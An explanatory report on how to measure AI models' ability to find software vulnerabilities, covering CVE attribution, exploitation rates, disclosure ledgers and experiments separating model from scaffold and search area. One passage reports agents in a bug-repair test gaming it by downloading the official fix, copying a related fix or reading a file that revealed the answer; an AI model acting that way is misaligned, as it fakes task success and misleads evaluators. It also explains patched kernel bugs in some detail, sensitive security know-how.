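Rejection is the only one of these causes that reflects the model's mistakes. The outside firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 5.8%. That is the closest thing to an error rate, but it covers a selected group because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. Maintainers may also be stricter than the firms. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security team for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, accepted one of five "confirmed" findings as a vulnerability and classed the other four as false alarms or ordinary bugs. Five findings in one heavily audited program can't establish a rate for hundreds of projects, but they are a good reason to check who confirmed the findings in a reported count.

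The 126 may also include bugs that were never among the 23,019. In April, VulnCheck's list of CVEs credited to Anthropic had 40 entries. Of these, 28 were in Firefox, and at least one dated from February, before Project Glasswing began. If the 126 is an expanded version of that list, it includes some bugs from earlier work.

VulnCheck's report also criticised Anthropic for not expanding its disclosure ledger, a public list of individual findings, beyond the original 1,611 entries. That was true at the time, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later noted that Anthropic had backfilled the ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

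### How a CVE comes to be credited to AI

Anyone counting the CVEs that AI found has to work out who or what found each one, usually from credit lines, advisories and researchers' accounts of their own work.

A CVE record can include a credits field, which *Never Emitted* (2026) describes as free text with a role attached, such as finder, reporter, coordinator or developer of the fix. One Firefox record credits seven people "using Claude". This credit shows that Claude was involved, but not whether it found the flaw alone or helped check a person's suspicion.

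Many CVE records have no credits. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, checked all 4,889 records published in a two-week period and found credits in 46.9%. None of the 570 records from GitHub, the 438 from Microsoft or the 416 from Linux had any. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's copy of the CVE list, drops the credits field. Someone who searches only that field would therefore find no AI discoveries among the Linux project's CVEs from that period, however many there were.

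A linked advisory sometimes credits somebody when the CVE record does not. This was true of all 238 GitHub records that Syed examined. An assessor who needs to know the finder should open the advisory, and the original bug report if it is public.

The most detailed accounts come from the finders. Garrity quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". The percentages are his impression, and he had also set up a running copy of the target for Claude to test its ideas on. The security company AISLE states in its post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that people choose the targets and oversee the system but do not make the discoveries. As in the PHP case, these accounts come from interested parties. They help establish who did each step, but not how much each step mattered.

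VulnCheck's report attributes 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery, combining two lists. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, began one of them by searching every CVE record for the word "anthropic". According to CSO, he got 75 results, but only 40 credited Anthropic's researchers. The others concerned affected products or were unrelated references. He kept adding to this list and later merged it with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which also tracks AI-assisted discoveries.

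If the Anthropic list contained only the 126 CVEs that VulnCheck counts elsewhere in its report, the Berkeley tracker supplied at least 935 of the 1,061. In that case, the total depends mostly on the tracker's criteria for "AI-assisted". The report does not explain those criteria or give a date range for the merged list.

AI labels miss every discovery whose finder used AI without saying so. When Garrity wrote in May, the number of CVEs in Google's Chrome browser was up 563% from the year before. He suspected AI tools but had no confirmation of which tools Google had used. Researchers face the same problem when they try to identify vulnerabilities that a company found itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which studies Project Glasswing as a natural experiment, counts a CVE as an internal find only on explicit evidence. Applying such a rule to AI labels gives a minimum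 count of AI-assisted discoveries.

Labels can also overstate AI's contribution. Participants at the CVE Program's forum described using AI to draft reports, translate messages and write CVE descriptions. People can use AI for these tasks even when they found the bug entirely by hand. GCVE's *Best Current Practice*, guidance from a separate vulnerability-numbering scheme, includes a tag for text generated by a language model. The tag describes how the record was produced, so a count of tagged records would mix bugs that AI found with bugs that people found and used AI to write up.

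A range reflects the evidence better than a single total. Suppose an assessor reads the advisories for 100 CVEs. In 20 cases there is good evidence that a model found the bug, in 10 cases someone mentions AI without explaining what it did, in 5 cases AI only wrote the report, and in 65 cases nobody mentions AI. The share that AI found is between 20% and 95%. To narrow that range, the assessor would have to ask the finders of the 75 unclear bugs how they found them, because the lack of any mention of AI isn't evidence that a person worked without it.

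### What the exploitation rate measures

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 CVEs, or 1.3%. This is close to the 1.4% it reports for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and it concludes that AI-discovered flaws do not appear inherently more likely to be exploited.

The two percentages are calculated differently. Attackers have exploited 1.3% of one group of CVEs. For the 1.4%, VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities during the half-year, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in that time. Leaving out the 148 flaws that had been public for more than a year lowers the 1.4% to about 1.0%, and some of the remaining flaws were probably also published before 2026.

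The rate for AI-attributed flaws is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the data are compatible with AI-attributed flaws being exploited somewhat less often than others, or about twice as often.

The rate is weak evidence of how valuable the finds were. It would be low if the AI mostly found minor bugs that no attacker wanted, but also if it found dangerous bugs that maintainers fixed before attackers could use them. Timing also affects the rate, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a CVE. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) acknowledges this delay. The type of software may also affect the rate. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the programs behind many websites, whereas many of Anthropic's published CVEs are in software such as encryption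 libraries and the network analyser Wireshark.

VulnCheck concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. A count of fourteen exploited flaws is evidence against claims that AI discoveries had already caused a wave of attacks, but it doesn't show whether people would have found the same flaws without AI, or how much damage the fixes prevented. A better test would compare AI-found and human-found flaws of the same age and severity in similar software.

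### The record to ask for

Anthropic's ledger shows how much of the necessary information a finder can publish without exposing users. For each finding, Anthropic posts a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match proves Anthropic had the same details by the time it posted the hash. The "date committed" beside each entry is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the posting. An assessor estimating lead time should use the posting date unless other evidence supports an earlier one.

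The details behind each hash include the project, the exact code version, the bug's location and the steps to reproduce it, but not the model version, the prompts, the cost or the runs that found nothing. Anthropic's total also combines the results of several Claude models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a set of rules for AI companies that want to issue CVEs themselves, requires reproducible evidence, human validation and a check for duplicates, but not a record of how the model was used. An assessor therefore usually has to ask for one.

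| Item | What to ask for | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model behind each finding, with dates | Comparing one model with another |
| Prompts | The full text, including hints and past bugs | Seeing how much of the answer the model was given |
| Targets tried | Every project and file searched, including those where nothing turned up | Calculating a success rate |
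| Failed runs | The number of runs on each target, and the false alarms | Estimating the chance of success and the true cost |
| Cost | Model fees, computing and staff time for the whole search | Comparing AI with other ways to spend the money |
| People involved | Who did each step, and for how long, including maintainers | Separating human work from the model's |
| Duplicates | Repeated findings, bugs already known and reports by others, with dates | Finding out what was new |

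Readers can't calculate the success rate or the cost per success unless a report includes failed runs. The WordPress search described earlier cost about $25. If the same team had also run 19 similar searches at the same price and found nothing, the one success would have cost about $500, and the success rate would be 5%.

Duplicates need dates because the dates may show that the AI made no difference to the discovery. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found several entries whose patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. By his account, AISLE had also found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it, so OpenSSL's users would have received that fix without Anthropic's model.

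## Separating the model from the software built around it

Even a complete record of one search, with its prompts, failed runs and costs, doesn't show how many of the same bugs the model would have found in a simpler scaffold. Finding out requires running the search again with one part changed. The smallest useful ablation tests two models in each of two scaffolds, as in the invented example about dividing credit for 30 bugs.

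### Setting up a fair test

An assessor who can run both the model and the scaffold should settle five things before the first run.

1. Which programs and bugs to test on. Some of the bugs should be too recent for any of the models to have met in training.
2. What the agents may look at. They need the code, but the web and the project's later history may contain the answer.
3. The prompt and the budget, which should be the same for every run.
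4. What counts as finding a bug, and how to count runs that crash or run out of time.
5. How many times to run each model in each scaffold. A record of which bugs each run found is more useful than a total.

Small oversights in a test's setup can affect the results more than the factor being studied. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes tests at Northwestern University in which AI agents had to repair 112 real bugs. One agent downloaded the official fix from the web, another copied a related fix from the project's history almost line for line, and a third read a configuration file that pointed to the answer. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. These instructions would probably also help agents find new bugs, so an evaluator who includes them in only one of two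 scaffolds will misjudge both.

An assessor who has results for each bug can check whether one scaffold's lead over another might be luck. Suppose scaffold A finds 12 bugs that scaffold B misses, and B finds 4 that A misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 8% of the time. The eight-bug lead therefore suggests that A is better, but another round of runs would be worth the money.

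### Tokens, money and repeated runs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and companies charge very different rates for them. Giving every model the same number of tokens favours the ones that report quickly. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by an engineer at the database company Materialize, reports that in limited tests Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it read more of the code before reporting. The extra reading took far more tokens, so a tight token limit would have cut it short.

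Comparing models on an equal budget favours cheaper ones, because they get more attempts. In *CRSBench Results*, the Open Source Security Foundation ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two models on 51 known bugs. Over three trials per bug, it found 47 with Opus 4.6 and 23 with Haiku 4.5. But an Opus trial cost $10.91 on average and a Haiku trial $1.09, so the price of three Opus trials would have bought thirty Haiku trials. The 27 additional Haiku trials per bug, which nobody ran, might have closed much of the gap.

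Repeated runs change the result in a way that a simple formula describes. If a system finds a bug with probability p in one run, the chance that it finds the bug at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a weak system has p = 20% and a strong one has p = 60%, the strong system is three times as likely to succeed in a single run. Their chances of succeeding at least once are 49% and 94% over three runs, and 89% and almost 100% over ten. An evaluator who reports only the best of ten runs would see little difference between the two.

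Real bugs vary in difficulty, so the formula doesn't work on an average success rate. On a larger set of 304 bugs, OpenSSF found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded in 62.9% of trials. If all the bugs had been equally hard, three trials each would have found 95% of them, but they found only 80.3% because the agent found some bugs much more reliably than others. A fuzzer's success rate on the same bugs rose only from 24.6% to 26.3%. Counting a bug as found if any of the three trials succeeded therefore widened the agent's lead from 38 points to 54, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. An evaluator should publish both the average and the best-of-several result.

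The best of several runs is a fair measure of what users would get if they can tell which run succeeded, but not otherwise. For memory errors, a checker such as AddressSanitizer can identify the successful run. For logic bugs, each extra run also produces more false alarms that a person has to read.

### Changing only the model or only the scaffold

In five published experiments, researchers varied both the model and the scaffold, at least partly one at a time. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* covers Gondar, a system for finding Java vulnerabilities that helped the team win a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. In *SWE-Test* (2026), Shi, Lin and colleagues asked agents to write an input that would make a program follow a chosen path. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), Lee, Kim and Zhang used a scaffold called SLYP to search compiled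 Windows software. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers missing permission checks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four search methods, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the detailed results.

| Experiment | What it counts | Same scaffold, different models | Same model, different scaffolds |
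|---|---|---|---|
| Gondar (Team Atlanta) | Working attacks, out of 54 | 27 to 41 | 18 to 37 |
| SWE-Test (Shi and colleagues) | Tasks solved | 23% to 55% | 0% to 30% |
| SLYP (Lee and colleagues) | Vulnerable functions, out of 64 | 42 to 64 | 49 to 64 |
| Permission checks (Semgrep) | Share of known bugs found | 7% to 38% | 6.5-fold difference |
| Logic bugs (Help Net Security) | Bugs rediscovered, out of 21 | 1 to 15 | 0 to 11 |

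Changing the model and changing the scaffold both matter in every row, and neither consistently has the larger effect. The ranges depend on what the researchers chose to include, since one very weak model or one badly designed scaffold widens the range in its column. Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more, because changing it made a 6.5-fold difference, larger than any gap between models in its test. But in a plain setup, its best model found 5.7 times the share of bugs that its worst model found, so a slightly weaker worst model would have reversed the conclusion.

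Gondar combines three AI agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. One agent discards function calls that an attacker couldn't exploit, a second writes inputs meant to reach the remaining dangerous calls, and a third tries to turn those inputs into working attacks. Jazzer runs alongside the agents and alters whatever they produce. Team Atlanta tested 15 configurations on the same 54 vulnerabilities: the full system with each of seven models, three versions with parts removed, and five baselines.

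Jazzer alone produced 8 attacks in 12 hours on 3 processor cores, and the same 8 in 24 hours on 50 cores. The full system produced 41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27 with GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model. The system exploited seven vulnerabilities only when it combined the agents with Jazzer. In Apache ZooKeeper, for instance, an agent built an archive file that almost worked as an attack, and Jazzer's random changes made it work.

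Without the agent that writes inputs to reach dangerous calls, Gondar reached 29 vulnerabilities instead of 42. Without the agent that builds attacks, it produced 18 attacks instead of 37. But removing an agent removes both the model's work at that stage and the software around it (the scaffold), so the loss of 19 attacks reflects both contributions. Comparing Gondar with the same model in a plain scaffold would better isolate the scaffold's contribution.

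The choice of bugs may also favour Gondar over Jazzer. Nineteen of the 54 were published CVEs, which the models may have seen in training, and 20 came from the contest for which Team Atlanta designed Gondar.

The models rank differently when cost is taken into account. GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, produced 35 attacks for $392, while three flagship models each produced 37 to 41 attacks at a total cost of about $2,400 to $3,100 per model. A team with $2,400 could have run GLM-5 six times.

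SWE-Test shows how much a model's score can depend on the software around it. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in Kimi Code, its own maker's scaffold, and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. It made a median of 243 tool calls in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in Kimi Code. GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code but lower in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once, so a score of 35% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points, and this change in ranking could be due to chance. Kimi-K2.6's fall from 35.0% to 3.7% is too large to be explained by chance.

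The 3.7% represents one success, which implies about 27 scored runs instead of 60. Shi and colleagues left out runs that returned no score. Evaluators who do this should report how many runs they left out, because otherwise a scaffold that breaks down on hard tasks will look better than it is.

### When two parts do the same work

Lee and colleagues divided the scaffold into two parts. One was a set of tools for reading compiled Windows code, and the other was control software that manages the model's notes and keeps it from stopping early. They used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout and counted how many of 64 vulnerable functions it found with each combination.

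| Control software | Basic tools | All of SLYP's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 49 | 62 |
| SLYP | 59 | 64 |

The tools alone add 13 functions and the control software alone adds 10, but together they add only 15. The two parts largely substitute for each other, unlike the new model and the good scaffold in the invented example, which reinforced each other. However, the list of 64 functions leaves no room for a larger gain. A company that already had the tools would gain 2 functions from buying the control software, and one that already had the control software would gain 5 from buying the tools.

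The result depends on the model as well. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 61 of the 64 bugs with basic tools, three fewer than SLYP. SLYP also used more tokens, 3.0 million per Windows component against 1.1 million for Codex. Lee and colleagues set no budget limit and reported the best of three runs for each component. They also built the list of 64 mostly from bugs that SLYP, Codex or Claude Code had found, so SLYP's score of 64 out of 64 doesn't mean that it found every such bug in the software.

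### One model in three scaffolds, and one that nobody could separate

Software has nothing obvious to detect when a permission check is missing, as on the invoice page that shows customers other people's bills. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, had people review 275 suspected cases in four codebases, and they judged 144 to be real. It then compared 17 configurations that it calls "raw", 16 of which were models with a standard prompt and no further scaffold. Those 16 each found between 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 38.2% (Claude Opus 5) of the real bugs.

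The seventeenth was Claude Mythos, which found 20 of the 144, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own scaffold, and says it cannot separate their effects, so the 13.9% is a score for the pair. Claude Security searches for many kinds of bug at once, which may have left less effort for permission checks. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and fixed matching rules to score the others. It says the matching rule changed its numbers enough that it is rerunning the tests.

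Semgrep may also have scored GLM 5.2 and Mythos against bug lists of different lengths. It reports that GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real bug found, which works out to about 19 bugs, one fewer than Mythos. Yet it reports a higher share for GLM 5.2, 16.0% against 13.9%. Nineteen bugs are 16.0% of 119, while Mythos's 20 bugs are 13.9% of 144. If the lists did differ, Semgrep's claim that GLM 5.2 was more thorough than Mythos is wrong, although models with much higher shares, such as Claude Opus 5, probably still did better than Mythos.

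The best evidence about scaffolds in this test comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which Semgrep ran in three of them. The share of bugs Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5, and in one scaffold it did worse than Mythos. Semgrep reports a share of 72.2% for a custom scaffold. If that was Sol's best result, its worst was about 11%, less than half of the 24.7% it found with only the standard prompt. A scaffold can evidently make a model find fewer bugs. Semgrep discloses that one of the scaffolds is its own product and keeps it out of its main tables. An outsider would still want to repeat the test on code that Semgrep's engineers had never worked with.

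### Logic bugs and the simplest method

Anthropic's researchers took 21 old logic bugs from four widely used libraries and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was fixed. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a run succeeded if any of them produced a different result in the fixed version. Each method got three runs per bug and counted as finding the bug if at least one run succeeded. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow.

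| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the code and tests its ideas | 11 | 20 |
| The model reasons informally about whether the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that would make the program reach a given point in its code. When given the rule, the model spotted 13 of the bugs during this method's code-reading step, but the symbolic execution software confirmed only two of them, so the scaffold discarded the other 11.

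Knowing the rule mattered far more than choosing between the two best methods. It raised the plain code-reading agent from 11 bugs to 20. An evaluator comparing scaffolds must therefore check whether one contains such a hint, perhaps in a specialist's long prompt.

The researchers also tested different models with the same code-reading method, without giving them the rule. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models may have found some of these from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found 0, Opus 4.5 found 1 and Mythos 5.2 found 5. Mythos 5.2 still found the most, but nine bugs is a very small sample. The models may also have done better on the other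 twelve because those bugs were easier, since Opus 4.5 found four of them despite recalling none of the 21.

The simplest method was not the best in every case. Help Net Security reports that informal correctness arguments exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to produce formal proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. More elaborate methods are probably most useful where someone can state precisely what the code must do.

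### Why sellers of models and sellers of scaffolds can both be right

Companies that sell security systems tend to say that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* calls "reliable operationalization" the real competitive advantage. According to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, Amazon Web Services promotes Project C2, a service based on automated mathematical reasoning, by claiming it is "finding things that the LLM models are not finding". Neither statement is a result from a test that varied the model and the system separately.

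The same goes for *Revelio*. Hou, Wang and colleagues claim in its subtitle that the scaffold is as important as the model. Their system scans every file with a cheap model, then uses a stronger one to build tests that trigger a memory checker. It found 14 manually confirmed security issues in nine heavily fuzzed projects for about $300. That is good evidence that cheap models are useful in a careful scaffold, but to support the subtitle, the team would have needed to run the same models in a plain scaffold, or better models in their own.

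Anthropic, which sells models, made the opposite claim in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) reports its statement that the model finds serious flaws without special tools, custom scaffolding or specialised prompts. Anthropic did give the model debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them, and its staff validated every flaw. The model found more than 500 flaws with this plain scaffold, but the count doesn't show whether it would have found more with a custom one. Anthropic also sells scaffolds, including Claude Security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they matter too.

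SWE-Test offers some evidence that better models need less help. Shi and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code with and without a tool that reports how close an input came to its target. The tool let Kimi-K2.6 solve 16 more of the 60 tasks, but its successor K3 only 6 more. The gain fell from 13 tasks to 9 between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and from 9 to 3 between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. Chance may explain part of these drops, because a lucky run without the tool makes the tool look less useful. The choice of scaffold can also hide a model's progress. Both Kimi models solved 21 tasks with the tool, but K3 solved 15 without it and K2.6 only 5.

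A better model can't make up for missing tools. Lee and colleagues also asked agents to prove the Windows bugs by crashing the real software, in 40 test cases that covered 32 vulnerabilities. Codex and Claude Code with basic tools failed in all 40 because they had no way to compile a test, run it on Windows or see the crash. SLYP succeeded in 23 with GPT-5.4 and 27 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Websites pose a similar problem. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a bug-hunting system that Joseph Thacker and a partner built over five months. At one point it used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. Adding a dedicated computer that stayed logged in helped most, because many missing permission checks can be found only with an account. An agent that searches source code for memory errors needs no account, so its scaffold can be much simpler.

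Checking is somewhere in between. About 80% of the raw findings from Thacker's system were false alarms, and a second agent told to disprove them brought that down to about 60%. Cloudflare built several stages of checking to filter what AI tools report. Newer models may take over some of this work, as Opus 4.7 seems to have done at Materialize, but anyone who sells or acts on a finding will usually want a check that doesn't depend on the model that produced it.

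A scaffold can also help just by making sure the model reads all the code. Eddie Zhang tested several tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. No model could have learned the answer, because no advisory, patch or write-up existed. PentesterLab reports that Strix, an autonomous agent, missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and that leading commercial models found it only some of the time. A model on Zhang's own hardware found it in every run, using a simple scaffold that went through the files one by one.

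Zhang's comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the budgets differed and, it seems, the models did too. The file-by-file review used about 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix. With the same number of tokens as Strix, it might have stopped before reaching the right file. With the same amount of money, it would probably have kept its advantage, since running a model on one's own machine costs little more than the electricity. The comparison also covers only one bug, and the account doesn't give the number of false alarms. It is more telling that almost every model recognised the flaw once the scaffold had given it the right file.

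## Separating the model from the choice of where to look

A scaffold that gives a model the right file has already done a large part of the search. The overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing server sits in a function of fewer than 60 lines. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the file around it has 1,653 lines and the whole kernel has about 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files. A model shown only the function has one short piece of code to judge. If it starts from the kernel instead, it must also pick the function out of about 130,000 times as much code, and its report has to stand out from the false alarms raised everywhere else.

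The chance of finding a particular flaw in a large codebase is therefore the product of three chances:

P(found) = P(the search reaches the right code) × P(the model reports the flaw there) × P(the report survives checking)

If a search reaches the right file 60% of the time, the model reports the flaw in 80% of those cases, and reviewers keep 75% of the correct reports, the search finds 36% of such flaws. A test on an isolated function measures only the second of these rates. It also measures it under easier conditions, because the model has less code to read.

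### Widening the search area step by step

An evaluator can measure the gap by giving the same model first the function that contains the bug, then the whole file, then the repository. Everything else should stay the same. At each step, the evaluator records how many runs report the bug, how many false alarms they raise and how much they cost. Repeating the steps on the repaired code shows whether the model detects the flaw itself or flags any code that looks dangerous.

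At the repository step, it also helps to record how many files the search goes through to reach the right one. Suppose a model ranks 35,000 files and puts the right one 200th. A random order would reach it after about 17,500 files on average, so the ranking saves a lot of work. But if a person had first narrowed the search to a subsystem of 50 files, even a random order would reach the right file after about 25, so the person's choice would have saved more work than the model's ranking.

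Sean Heelan, a security researcher, ran a small version of this experiment on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free bug by hand in the code that handles logins (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*). In this type of bug, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of code, without tools, and it reported the bug in 8 of 100 runs. With about 12,000 lines, it reported the bug in 1 of 100. If the extra code had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

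Reading less code at a time was also much cheaper per success. Each success took about 340,000 input tokens with the smaller input, which was about 27,000 tokens long, and about 10 million with the larger one, which was about 100,000. Splitting the larger input into pieces of the smaller size would therefore save money if there were fewer than about 30 pieces. This estimate is rough because the test with the larger input had only one success.

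Even in the smaller test, o3 had substantial help. Heelan told it to look for use-after-free bugs and explained how ksmbd works. He also included every function the login code called, down to three levels of calls, because the bug could not be understood with fewer. Someone who didn't know the bug wouldn't have known how many levels to include.

The larger test also produced a correct report of a bug Heelan had not known about, a use-after-free in the logoff code, which he came across while reading the output. The smaller test had focused on the login code, so narrowing the search improved the odds of finding the known bug but left out the new one. Heelan puts the ratio of useful reports to noise in this case at about 1 to 50.

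### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe using a simple scaffold for the searches they published in April 2026. They put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access. They then started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them, adding debugging tools as needed. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a bug report with a demonstration attack.

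To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each run a different file. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins would score 5. The runs began with the highest-scoring files. AddressSanitizer confirmed memory errors. A final Mythos run judged whether each report was real and interesting, which filtered out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

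It is unclear whether people also narrowed the search within each project. Becker and Martin (2026) state that Anthropic targeted specific subsystems, in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, a white paper from the security company Theori. Carlini and colleagues mention only the ranking, and say that the model scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel over several hours. Hundreds of files are at most a few percent of the kernel's 35,000, so the ranking, a person or both must have excluded nearly all of them.

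The searches cost much more than the runs that succeeded. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the one that Anthropic showcased. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found several other flaws. The run that found the showcased OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In most runs the model was probably looking at other files, so one success in a thousand runs doesn't mean that it had a 0.1% chance of spotting the bug.

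The OpenBSD bug is much harder to recognise than the FreeBSD one. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the holes between them. Its code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. If one report both removed the last hole from the list and added a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. It looks impossible for one report to do both, because the range would have to start at or before the hole and also after the last byte the receiver had reported.

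The start of an attacker's range can count as both earlier than the start of the hole and later than the last reported byte, because byte numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD determines which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock, the last reported byte is at 3, and the attacker's range starts at 8. The shorter way from 1 to 8 is backwards, so 8 counts as earlier than 1. The shorter way from 3 to 8 is forwards, so 8 also counts as later than 3. To find the bug, a model has to identify the missing check, the wraparound and the missing list entry, and work out how they combine.

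In another Anthropic test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from the same roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, while the older models took full control of none. Because the starting points were fixed, better target selection across projects can't explain the gap. But the crash counts don't show how many of the bugs were new.

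### Three re-tests with other models

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc each tested whether widely available models could find the same bugs.

AISLE ran the easiest version. Its founder, Fort, describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how he cut out the vulnerable functions and sent each one to eight small or cheap models in a single request, without tools. For FreeBSD, he told the models that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length value comes from the incoming message. All eight reported the overflow. For OpenBSD, only GPT-OSS-120b, a small model that anyone can download, explained the whole bug. Kimi K2 came close, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

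Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that AISLE's prompts described how the bug works. The published OpenBSD prompt did ask the models to consider what happens when the byte numbers wrap around, which is the hardest step. But Semgrep's claim that such a description makes the bug reliably findable is too strong, because seven of the eight models still failed to explain it fully.

After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b, another of the models, also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the vulnerable code reported the bug, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported a vulnerability. Every model except GPT-OSS-120b raised at least one false alarm, and that model's three correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

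Across the six models, an alarm was only 1.5 times as likely on the vulnerable code as on the repaired code. If one function in a thousand contained such a flaw, then at those rates the probability that a flagged function had one would be only about 1.5 in a thousand. Ordinary functions probably trigger fewer false alarms than repaired versions of vulnerable ones, so a real search might do better. A perfect score on vulnerable code is weak evidence on its own, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would also get one.

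Semgrep tested five models on both the whole file and the single function, eight times each, with a prompt that asked for the vulnerability. The table shows how many of the eight runs correctly identified the bug as their main finding. Numbers in brackets count further runs that mentioned the right function only as a secondary finding. An OpenBSD run counts as correct if it explained at least two of the bug's three parts.

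| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (7) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 (2) | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 (1) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 (1) | 7 | 1 (7) | 8 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ in places from its totals and text. They leave out a DeepSeek run that mentioned all three parts of the OpenBSD bug but then concluded the code was safe.

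Narrowing the search from the file to the function raised the number of correct runs from 2 to 35 out of 40 for FreeBSD, and from 1 to 28 for OpenBSD. However, only 3 of those 28 runs explained all three parts, and most of the others missed the wraparound. Semgrep's headline that no model found the bugs without very revealing hints also depends on counting only the main finding. In seven of its eight whole-file runs, Opus 4.6 named the vulnerable FreeBSD function after first reporting something else, so an engineer who read the entire report would have seen it.

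Isolating a function can also remove information. Semgrep's top score for the FreeBSD bug required the model to mention the 400-byte limit or the resulting 304-byte overflow, and no run earned it. Code outside the function sets that limit, so a model that saw only the function would have had to know the number already.

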